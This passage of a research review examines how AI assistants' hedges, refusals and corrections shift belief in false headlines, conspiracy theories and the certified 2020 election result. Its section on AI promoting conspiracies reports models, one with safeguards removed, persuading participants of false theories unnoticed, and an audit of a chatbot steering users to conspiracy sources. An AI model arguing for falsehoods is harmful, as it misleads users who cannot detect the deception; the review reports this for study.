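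| True | Called false | 4 | −12.0 |

Without the adjustment, belief in the two false headlines that left ChatGPT unsure rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 16.4), so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. Part of the rise may be unrelated to ChatGPT's uncertainty, because in the adjusted figures belief rose slightly even for false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly rejected. The unsure replies raised belief by about 7 points more than the correct rejections did.

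The interval accounts for the choice of participants but not for the choice of headlines, and there were only two headlines. Both satirized Trump's supporters. One claimed that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to fake its Black members, and the other that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for "being too Mexican". Besides expressing doubt, ChatGPT said that someone with racist views might well want Taco Bell shut down, and it discussed how people would condemn Blacks 4 Trump if the blackface claim were true. Such remarks could make a story sound more plausible, so the rise may have come from them and not from the missing verdict.

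Participants saw ChatGPT reject 22 of the 40 headlines, usually as "highly unlikely" to be true. The headlines it did not reject may also have seemed more credible by comparison, much like the headlines without warnings in the implied truth experiments. That inference would have been reasonable here, since 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true.

DeVerna and colleagues planned to test whether ChatGPT's replies helped people tell true headlines from false ones, and found that the replies did not help. They sorted the results by ChatGPT's verdict afterwards and call that analysis exploratory. The analysis is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that unsure answers in general make people believe false claims.

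Another group could choose whether to see each reply. People who opened the unsure replies were 28 points more likely to believe the two false headlines than people who did not. But people who opened the replies that correctly called a headline false were also 29 points more likely to believe it, so many had probably made up their minds before they clicked.

### "Unverifiable" verdicts from a chatbot with live search

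*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 705 Americans and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one, and then rated it again. The chatbot opened its first reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", followed by its reasons and sources.

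The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which searched different news outlets and had instructions to reflect different political principles. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second. The table gives the average change in trust after each verdict.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
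|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |

For false headlines, a verdict of "Unverifiable" lowered trust more than 60% as much as a correct "False" did in the first study, and more than 75% as much in the second. For true headlines, the effect went in opposite directions in the two studies. Not all of these shifts were statistically significant, and they come from a small share of the conversations, because both versions gave the correct verdict on at least 80% of headlines.

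These averages combine the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the chatbot, so they do not show whether people reacted differently to an "Unverifiable" verdict from a chatbot with the opposite leaning. Political leaning made little difference overall, but the first study found an exception. When the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline that was politically distant from the participant, trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. A Republican who asks a seemingly left-leaning assistant whether Biden won is in much the same position.

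He and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so some of the change could have come from rating them again. That effect is probably small. When people in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, their belief in a conspiracy theory fell by only 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, a fall of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 12% of the scale.

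A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign the verdicts at random. The chatbot may have labelled a headline "Unverifiable" because the story was obscure or odd, and people might have trusted it less on a second look for the same reason. The explanations under the label could also have changed people's minds. For example, the chatbot might have written that no major outlet had carried the story, which is evidence against it even without a verdict.

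### Why the two results differ

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their findings differ from the earlier ones. Their chatbot had live search and instructions to check facts, their headlines were all recent, and their participants held real conversations instead of looking at screenshots.

Live search seems the most likely explanation for the opposite results on false headlines. If an AI has just searched the news and found nothing to support a dramatic story, its failure to confirm the story is a reason to doubt it. The version of ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues used in January 2023 could not look anything up, so its failure to confirm a claim was a much weaker reason for doubt. DeVerna and colleagues also note that their result contradicts earlier research in which people took an uncertain fact-check to mean the claim was false. The later result fits that research better.

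The study by He and colleagues therefore neither supports nor refutes DeVerna and colleagues' finding that unsure answers raise belief in false claims. It cannot refute the finding because DeVerna and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the replies, which gives them better evidence of cause and effect for the two headlines they covered. In both studies, wrong verdicts misled people.

The effect of a non-answer about a certified result may depend on how the user words the question. In three of He and colleagues' four comparisons, an inconclusive verdict lowered trust in whatever claim the person had asked about. If that holds for elections, someone who asks "Was the 2020 election stolen?" and gets no verdict would become less inclined to believe it was, while someone who asks "Did Biden win?" would become less sure that he did. DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest instead that leaving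 the question about a stolen election unanswered is riskier, because belief in true headlines barely changed when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

Other research gives some reason to worry about true claims that nobody confirms. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. It also reports that only 11% of fact-checks by PolitiFact and 29% of those by Snopes rate a claim true or mostly true. Someone who doubts the result can easily find an article rejecting a particular fraud claim, but fact-checkers seldom publish the kind of confirmation that an assistant gives when it plainly answers "Biden won".

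### Correct answers in a hesitant tone

In both headline studies the AI lacked or failed to find the information it needed, whereas an assistant that hedges about the 2020 election already has the answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the second case with 304 Americans. Participants judged statements of opinion and factual claims drawn from questions that people had typed into search engines. They then read an AI's response and could revise their judgment. The AI was always right about the factual claims, but some responses were neutral, some were emphatic, and some contained phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer".

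Participants marked how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100. Wu and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. If the AI supported a claim, someone who moved from 40 to 55 would score 15, and someone who moved from 40 to 30 would score −10.

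The average shift was 15.6 points after a neutral response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 10.6 after a hesitant one. Hesitation reduced the AI's influence by about a third compared with a neutral tone. People also moved away from the AI's position more often after a hesitant response, about 23% of the time compared with about 18% for the other tones. These figures combine the factual and opinion tasks, and people generally moved further on facts.

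Since the AI's factual answers were correct, these results suggest that an assistant should not sound unsure about something it can establish. But they probably understate the harm of a real hedge about an election. Wu and colleagues' hesitant answers still included the right answer and a source, as in "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", whereas a hedge such as "many people have raised questions about the count" leaves out who won. The tone had much less effect on people who began with a strong view, so someone who has been sure for years that Trump won in 2020 would probably not change their view much after any of these answers.

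### Uncertainty, evasion and company rules

An assistant can be honest without settling a claim, as when it says on election night that officials are still counting. Admitting uncertainty need not help a false claim if the assistant also explains what the evidence does and does not support. In the days after a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024, almost nothing was known about the man's motives. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 472 people who held conspiracy theories about the shooting to discuss those theories with an AI, talk with it about an unrelated subject, or only read a list of the known facts. When discussing the theories, the AI often stressed how much remained unknown, but it distinguished unanswered questions from evidence of a plot. These discussions lowered belief in the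 theories by about 7 points out of 100 more than the unrelated conversations did.

This approach differs from ChatGPT's response to the Taco Bell story, which left the claim open and added reasons it might be true. An assistant could apply the first approach to a close race still under recount by saying that the winner is not yet known and, if true, that nobody has produced evidence of fraud. Once officials have certified the result and the courts have ruled, as with 2020, the winner is known, so an assistant that claims to be uncertain misleads the user.

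Chatbots in public use have also given evasive answers about elections. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) audited how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories. xAI's Grok-2 Mini "Fun Mode" was largely non-committal when asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election. It also directed users to sources that promoted conspiracy theories. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave stock replies to 36 of the audit's questions, which the researchers took as a strong sign that Google had built it to avoid political risk.

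Users may not be able to tell whether an AI hasn't answered because of a company's rule or because it lacks information. Stock wording is one clue that a rule is responsible, because a reply repeated word for word across many different questions is unlikely to reflect the information the model has about each. But *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also describes refusals that are worded differently each time and give some context but no useful answer. A user could easily take one of these for honest uncertainty and see it as a reason to doubt the election result.

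Research on refusals has mostly focused on how people feel about them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of refusing a request and measured reactions such as frustration, satisfaction and willingness to use the assistant again, but not whether people changed their minds about a fact.

Research on two-sided answers has a similar gap. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a large user study in which people approved of balanced answers on contentious political issues nearly as much as one-sided ones, with a loss of less than 10%. That is a good reason for a company to prefer balance on abortion or taxes. But readers may also approve of a balanced answer about who won an election, and their approval would not show whether the answer had misinformed them.

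An experiment on refusals would probably need to be much larger than these. DeVerna and colleagues compared groups of about 240 people, which is partly why their confidence interval is nearly 15 points wide. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who hold the belief and *d* is the change to detect. If 30% of people think an election was stolen and a refusal raises that to 32%, the experiment would need about 8,400 people in each group. Measuring each person's belief beforehand would reduce that number.

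## Fact-checks and AI conversations that contradict false claims

An assistant that plainly names the winner contradicts users who believe the election was stolen. For years, researchers have studied the effects of contradicting false beliefs, first with fact-checks and more recently with AI models that argue against conspiracy theories. Their findings mainly concern the third step of the chain, belief about the result, and to a lesser extent the fourth, trust in election administration.

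### The search for a backfire effect

Companies would have a good reason to keep assistants silent if correcting a false belief made people hold it more firmly. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a case after giving students a news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some copies added that an official investigation had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not read it. The samples were small, and this "backfire effect" appeared on only some topics, but for years many people took it as proof that facts cannot change partisan beliefs.

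Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire among more than 10,000 people across 52 topics, including some of the most divisive in American politics, and did not find it. In 2021 they reported tests of 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the false claims raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

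According to Costello and colleagues, estimates that pool many studies show that correcting conspiracy theories and similar claims has reliable but modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. A plain answer may therefore fail to persuade someone who is sure that the 2020 election was stolen, but it is unlikely to strengthen that belief.

### How quickly corrections fade

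The benefit of a single fact-check wears off within weeks. During the 2020 campaign, Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments in which 17,629 Americans answered questions about political claims, some after reading fact-checks, and answered again later. After a week, 48.9% of the effect on beliefs remained, and after more than two weeks, 34.3% remained, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives these figures, which replace the 66% and 50% reported in the researchers' 2023 article. Of the six fact-checks that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one still had a clear effect.

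If a correction's effect fades, that matters less for an assistant than for a newspaper, because a user can ask the assistant again whenever the question comes up, as long as it still answers.

### Beliefs that change while attitudes do not

Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) studied how people respond to fact-checks of Trump. In his 2016 convention speech, Trump described crime as rising, although the long-term trend was downward. Trump supporters who read a fact-check gave more accurate answers about crime, but they liked Trump no less. The corrected figures from the 2020 campaign show the same pattern. Fact-checks changed ratings of the politicians and institutions involved by an average of 0.80 points on a "feeling thermometer", which usually runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Their effect on factual beliefs was about 13 times as large.

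Voters can rationally keep supporting a politician after learning that he made a false claim. A voter may support Trump because of taxes, judges or immigration, reasons that don't depend on a crime statistic. Voters may also expect politicians to exaggerate, so they learn nothing new from one more exaggeration.

Doubts about elections can survive a correction for similar reasons. Someone who learns that one batch of ballots was genuine can still believe that others were not. But the belief that Biden won is more closely tied to his legitimacy than a crime statistic is to Trump's popularity, since people who think Biden lost have an obvious reason to deny that he gained power rightly. The experiments also measured feelings about politicians rather than willingness to accept defeat, so convincing people that Biden won might do more for losers' consent than these results suggest.

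### Corrections about voter fraud

Corrections have worked less well on voter fraud than on most subjects. In 2019 Mirya Holman and Celeste Lay reported that corrections of false beliefs about fraud in the 2016 election worked poorly. Press fact-checks also had little effect on Republicans who had seen the 2018 tweets alleging fraud.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* describes two later studies with disappointing results. In one, by Bailard, Porter and Gross, fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections. In the other, Carey and colleagues persuaded participants that specific rumours about the 2022 governor's race in Arizona were false, but participants' broader beliefs about fraud stayed the same.

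Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (*Accurate Information*) suspected that the earlier corrections had been too brief. In the four days before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two online courses. One covered election security in roughly 24 modules and debunked fraud claims from both parties. The other taught the three branches of government. Both courses included an AI tutor and rewarded participants for learning the material, but not for changing their minds.

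The election course raised belief in the integrity of the 2020 election by 10.9 points out of 100 compared with the other course. Among people who started below the middle of the scale, the gain was 15.2 points. The election course also raised general confidence in US elections by 9.6 points. The effects persisted in a follow-up two weeks later, after Trump had won.

Stagnaro and colleagues show that many Republicans who doubt the 2020 result will respond to evidence if they get enough of it. Few people would take a course like theirs unpaid, and an AI assistant's answer is usually only a paragraph or two long. However, an assistant can address the particular allegation that worries the user, which a course or a newspaper fact-check cannot do.

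### AI conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested how much such tailoring helps. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation in which the AI tried to persuade them that the theory was false by countering the evidence they had given. The others talked with the AI about an unrelated subject. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

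In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among the others, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Both were drops of about 20% from the starting level. More than a quarter of the treated participants in the first experiment ended below 50, meaning they now thought the theory more likely false than true. Belief had not measurably rebounded after ten days or two months. Porter, who studies fact-checking, told Science that what stood out was that "it worked so well for so long".

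Among participants who had named fraud in the 2020 election as their theory, belief in it fell by 10.6 points more than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 15.7).

In 2026 the journal published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says that the study's researchers inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data set. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the average reduction was still about 20%. The 10.6-point figure for 2020 fraud comes from the original analysis, so it may be slightly off.

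Other experiments also make it unlikely that these errors caused the main result. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result twice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced such beliefs among 1,224 Americans who held them. In the days after the activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, Costello and colleagues found that AI conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the murder by 7.5 points more than unrelated conversations did, and by 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did.

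### Conversations about the 2020 election

The most relevant test for election denial is *Dialogues on Democracy*, which reports two experiments conducted before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed claims of election fraud. Some discussed their claims with an AI that responded with evidence. Others talked with an AI that told them the claims were false but was instructed not to argue from evidence or reason. No experiment has come closer to testing an assistant that states the result without explaining it. The second experiment also included a group that debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

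The table shows differences in belief after the conversation, in points out of 100, from the main analysis by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues.

| Comparison | Belief that fraud changed the 2020 outcome | Confidence in the person's own fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence instead of a bare denial, first experiment | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Evidence instead of cats and dogs, second experiment | −3.6 | −4.4 |
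| Bare denial instead of cats and dogs, second experiment | −2.3 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Evidence reduced belief in fraud, but only about a third as much as in the 2024 study. Chance may explain part of the difference, because few people in the earlier study had named election fraud. Hopkins and colleagues also recruited only Republicans, who talked to the AI while Trump was again running for president.

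The effect of the bare denial depended on the analysis. In the preregistered analysis, it lowered belief that fraud changed the outcome by 3.3 points, slightly more than the evidence did. It did not reduce people's confidence in their own specific claims in either analysis. Perhaps some participants conceded the general point because the AI was so firm, but kept the reasons for their original view.

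Even the conversations with evidence did not measurably change whether participants expected officials to count the 2024 votes fairly, which was the experiments' closest measure of trust in election administration. Like the fact-checks in Arizona, these conversations changed beliefs about one election but did little to increase trust in the next.

### Why evidence matters more than conversation

Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts* removed parts of the original AI conversation one at a time to see which ones made it effective. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. Replies half as long worked at least as well. An AI told to inform people rather than persuade them lowered belief by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. The experiment could have missed differences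 of up to about six points, so these versions may not be equally effective.

Taking away the evidence had a much larger effect. When the AI still said the theory was false but could not use facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Belief falls slightly even among people who talk with an AI about something else, so the denial itself may have accounted for two or three of those points, close to the 2.3 points in the main analysis of *Dialogues on Democracy*.

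A second experiment tested a single message from GPT-5.2, tailored to what each participant had written. The message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This is encouraging for ordinary assistants, because many users ask only one question.

Evidence from an AI can persuade people who do not trust AI very much. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated that a conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI, although people with more trust changed their minds more. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect also holds when participants think they are talking to a human. If the evidence is the main reason people change their minds, a Republican who suspects an assistant of leaning left might still respond to the hand count in Georgia or the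 Cyber Ninjas review in Arizona.

### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

The same ability can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked a total of 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

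| AI model | Change when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference to how well it spread conspiracy theories. Telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced that effect by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes set out the facts and then argued against the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against them so often that belief fell by 14.0 points even among people whose AI was told to raise it.

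Corrections also reversed the effect of the AI's false claims in the first experiment. After arguing for a theory, the AI admitted in a second conversation that it had misled participants, and it rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its initial level. But the correction came immediately and from a source that admitted the deception, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

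Participants did not seem to notice when the AI was misleading them. When it promoted a theory, they rated its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, than when it debunked one. People therefore cannot be relied on to reject an assistant's false answer about an election, and the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on the company's instructions.

### What an assistant gains and risks by taking a position

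Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that short conversations with AI moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, and that the most informative chatbots were also prone to making false claims. This gives companies a reason to be careful about persuasion in general, since an assistant that argued for a candidate could sway many voters who didn't notice its errors. Naming the winner of a certified election is much less risky in this respect, because anyone can check the answer against public records and the assistant does not have to say who deserved to win.

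Saying only "Biden won" would probably shift a committed doubter's belief by a few points at most. Adding the results of the recounts and court cases should help more. The assistant does not need to try to persuade, since the version that only informed people did about as well as the one that set out to persuade them. The messages that worked best answered the participant's own reasons, but someone who asks "Who won in 2020?" hasn't given any, so an assistant may have to wait for a follow-up question before it can do as well.

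Requiring every sentence to be true is not enough to prevent harm. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when instructed to use only accurate arguments, because it could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. An accurate hedge about the 2020 vote count can mislead in the same way.

People can also leave a conversation that contradicts their beliefs. In the first experiment of *Dialogues on Democracy*, about 15% of those assigned to a chat with evidence dropped out, compared with 7% of those who chatted with the AI that only denied their claims. Counting the dropouts as unpersuaded barely changed the average effect, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study. An assistant's users have not, and those who most dislike the answer may stop reading after the first line.

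## A 2024 trial of AI messages and other attempts to raise trust in election administration

Trust in election administration is the fourth step in the path from an AI's non-answer to weaker consent, and it is harder to change than belief about a single election. The AI conversations that lowered Republicans' belief in fraud in the 2020 election did not measurably change whether they expected a fair count in 2024. Other researchers have tried to raise this trust directly, by explaining how officials run elections or by quoting people sceptics might believe. Their experiments give a rough idea of what users miss when an assistant declines to answer or only supplies a link.

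### AI-written prebunking before the 2024 vote

Linegar and colleagues tested prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they encounter it in full. They ran the test on 5,432 registered voters from YouGov's online panel in the last twelve days before the 2024 election. Half the voters, chosen at random, received material refuting rumours about either voter fraud or voter rolls, the official lists of registered voters. The other half received a placebo on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote.

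OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the material. About one in nine participants read it as articles, and the rest discussed it with a chatbot that followed a script. The chatbot introduced a rumour, gave the facts against it, asked for the participant's reaction and answered questions before moving to the next. Its facts came from the articles and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

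All participants then read two published articles that made the false claims. The ones on voter fraud, for example, described lawsuits alleging that enough noncitizens had registered in Arizona and Nevada to swing a close race. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with the rumours and how confident they were in the national vote count. Between November 11 and 15, after Trump had won, 4,385 of them answered again.

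The table shows how far people who received prebunking differed from people who received the placebo.

| Group | Belief in the rumours, before the election | Belief in the rumours, after | Confidence in the national count, before | Confidence in the national count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Democrats | −0.29 | −0.07 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) | +0.09 (could be chance) |
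| Independents | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Republicans | −0.31 | −0.19 (could be chance) | +0.25 | +0.06 (could be chance) |

After people read the false articles, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by about 0.13 in the prebunking group, so the prebunking more than cancelled the articles' effect. Prebunking also lowered belief in rumours on the topic it had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. The effect on these other rumours may have been larger because participants had not just read articles promoting them.

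Almost a third of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues excluded them and people who had clicked straight through the articles, the initial effect on belief in the rumours grew from 0.32 to 0.46 points. Republicans were less likely to send at least three messages when the chatbot was refuting rumours (64%) than when it was discussing placebo topics (71%), which may mean that some of the people who most needed the information lost patience with the chatbot.

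The articles and the chatbot had similar effects, though too few people read the articles for the trial to detect a small difference. According to WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, an earlier trial by the same team that used only articles also reduced belief in election rumours, with a weaker effect a week later and no sign of a partisan backlash.

### How the gains compare with the effect of the result

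The winner effect among Republicans was about one point. This was roughly six times the average gain in confidence from prebunking, and four times the gain from prebunking among Republicans.

It is unclear whether the gain from prebunking lasted. After the election, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in confidence ran from about −0.06 to 0.21, which includes both zero and the original gain of 0.16. Linegar and colleagues suggest that the large partisan shifts after the result made any remaining effect hard to detect. Many Republicans became more confident whether or not they had received prebunking, which left less room for a difference between the groups.

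The election result also limits what the trial can show about losers' consent. Republicans had the most doubts beforehand and then won. Democrats lost, but their confidence was already high, averaging 8.4 out of 10, and the later difference among them could be due to chance. A Trump defeat would have been a much better test of whether prebunking helps losing voters accept a result.

Much more extensive instruction has produced larger gains. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* found that a paid online course raised conservative Republicans' expectation of a sound 2024 election by 8.5 points out of 100. The course had never mentioned that election, so participants seem to have applied what they learned about procedures to a new case. The 0.16-point gain in the trial by Linegar and colleagues equals 1.6 points on a 100-point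 scale.

About a third of the course's effect remained two weeks later, after Trump's victory. General confidence in elections was 3.6 points higher than in the comparison group, and belief in the integrity of the 2020 election was 3.4 points higher. These estimates are conservative, because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had reverted to their original view. But participants earned an average of $8.85 for a long task, and people who accept such an offer may be unusually open to new information.

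When an assistant refuses to answer, the user misses something much more like the short messages than the course. If a good explanation raises confidence by a sixth of a point out of 10, a typical user who is refused one misses a gain of about that size, in addition to any harm from what the user reads into the refusal.

### Why confidence in people's own ballots did not move

Linegar and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were that officials would correctly count their own ballot and the ballots in their county. In this analysis, prebunking raised confidence in the national count by 0.17 points. It raised participants' confidence in the count of their own ballots by only 0.07 points and in the county count by 0.04, and both of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

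Linegar and colleagues attribute this difference to the content of the rumours. Someone who stops believing that noncitizens swing elections in Arizona has a reason to trust the national result more, but no new reason to think that a clerk in Ohio will count their own ballot. The difference between the effects is uncertain, because the data are compatible with a gain of up to 0.14 points in confidence in people's own ballots.

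Voters also have first-hand evidence from casting their own ballots, and an AI message can add little to that. Several studies cited by Linegar and colleagues have linked voters' satisfaction with voting in person or by mail to their confidence in elections. These links do not prove that a good voting experience creates trust, since people who already trust officials may also rate the experience more highly.

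The same difference probably applies to non-answers. If an assistant declined to name the president, few people would doubt that their own vote counted, but more might doubt the count in other states.

### Statements from allies and facts about safeguards

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, compared two ways of defending an election result. Their US experiment had 3,772 participants and ran just before the 2022 midterms. One group read articles in which Republican leaders, judges and governors, and Trump's own attorney general, affirmed Biden's victory or rejected the fraud claims. These sources were credible because they spoke against their party's interest. A second group read articles, adapted from a CISA website, that explained safeguards for mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter rolls. A third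 group read about subjects such as cooking sauces and hiking.

They repeated the design with 2,949 people in Brazil in February 2023, four months after Bolsonaro's defeat and a month after his supporters stormed Congress. This time most of the credible sources were allies of Bolsonaro, including one of his sons.

| Share of participants | Unrelated articles | Credible sources | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
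| United States: said Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| United States: the same, Republicans only | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazil: the same, the third of participants warmest towards Bolsonaro | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

Among Republicans, the statements from other Republicans raised acceptance of Biden's victory by 11 points. The facts about safeguards raised it by six, even though those articles were about the coming midterms and did not discuss who had won in 2020. In both countries, the effects were often largest among the people most inclined to believe in fraud, partly because many others already gave the most trusting answer available.

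In the United States, credible sources did more to increase acceptance of Biden's victory, while the explanations did more to reduce estimates of how much fraud had occurred. In Brazil, the explanations did measurably better on four of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud. The effects of the explanations may also last longer, though the evidence for this is weak. In December, Americans who had read them still gave lower estimates of fraud in 2020, while the credible sources no longer had a detectable effect on acceptance of Biden's victory. But the December estimates of these effects were too imprecise to distinguish from the first ones.

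The explanations in these two experiments included a warning that "politically-motivated groups" were using misleading tactics to sow distrust. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested the explanations on American participants with and without this warning. The explanations significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud when shown without the warning, and none when shown with it. However, when the two versions were compared directly, they differed clearly on only one measure. Among Republicans, belief in false statements about elections fell from 41.3% to 19.7% without the warning and to 24.4% with it. An AI assistant would probably do better to give the facts without warning people about who spreads misinformation.

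Even the version without the warning barely changed general confidence in the 2022 election, much like the fact-checks about Arizona's governor's race.

### Messages from election officials

State and local officials have made many short videos about how they protect elections. Gaudette, Hill and colleagues tested ten of them on 8,338 Americans within three weeks of the 2022 midterms (*Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?*). People in the comparison groups watched an advertisement for insurance or cars. One 30-second video from officials in a viewer's own state raised trust in that state's elections by about a fifth of the initial gap between Democrats and Republicans. Trust rose among Republicans and among people who had expressed the least trust beforehand. Videos about safeguards in Arizona and Virginia also raised trust in elections outside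 the viewers' own states.

The likely reason is that many voters do not know what election officials do. Gaudette and colleagues cite a survey by Stewart in which only 15% of voters knew that officials verify signatures, while 64% said that knowing this would make them more confident. For the tests that officials run on voting machines before an election, 41% knew about them and 74% said that knowing would make them more confident. People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, but the video experiments also suggest that learning what officials do raises confidence.

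Reassurance without an explanation did worse. An early report on these tests by Gaudette, Hill and colleagues (2023) describes a Colorado video in which a Republican former secretary of state and the Democrat then in office agreed that elections were secure. The video had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Videos that showed the steps officials take were generally the most persuasive. In the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don’t concede?*, one interviewed researcher says it is persuasive to tell people that either side can object on the spot if they see fraud. The researcher also thinks explanations help people separate complaints about gerrymandering or access to voting from doubts about the count.

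Explanations also help when a count is slow. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Lockhart, Gaudette and Hill (2024) ran an experiment with nearly 10,000 people. Learning that Arizona had taken several days to report its results lowered participants' trust, but first watching a video in which an official explained the delay offset the loss. An assistant that says on election night that officials are still counting could therefore also explain why counting takes time, since the accurate answer alone might lower trust.

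People outside the election offices can also vouch for a count. In *Can citizen election observation increase public confidence in US elections?*, Barker, Samet and Hyde (2026) told participants that trained nonpartisan observers had monitored an election and approved of it. In some of their experiments, the election was imaginary and the participant's preferred candidate had lost. The observers' approval made participants more confident in the result and more likely to acknowledge that the declared winner had really won. The experiments with a losing candidate test losers' consent more directly than anything in the trial of AI messages, though losing an imaginary election probably hurts less than losing a real one.

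Barker and colleagues also used a real case, the Carter Center's observation of the 2022 midterms in Fulton County, Georgia, and again found a gain in confidence. The gains appeared among both Republicans and Democrats. The observers' approval seemed to work mainly by reassuring people who were unsure, rather than by persuading the strongest sceptics.

Post-election audits also check officials' work, and Linegar and colleagues cite research linking these audits to voter confidence. But many Republicans continued to reject Biden's win after the Cyber Ninjas review in Arizona, which suggests that an audit's result isn't enough to end doubts.

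### Messages that voters can ignore

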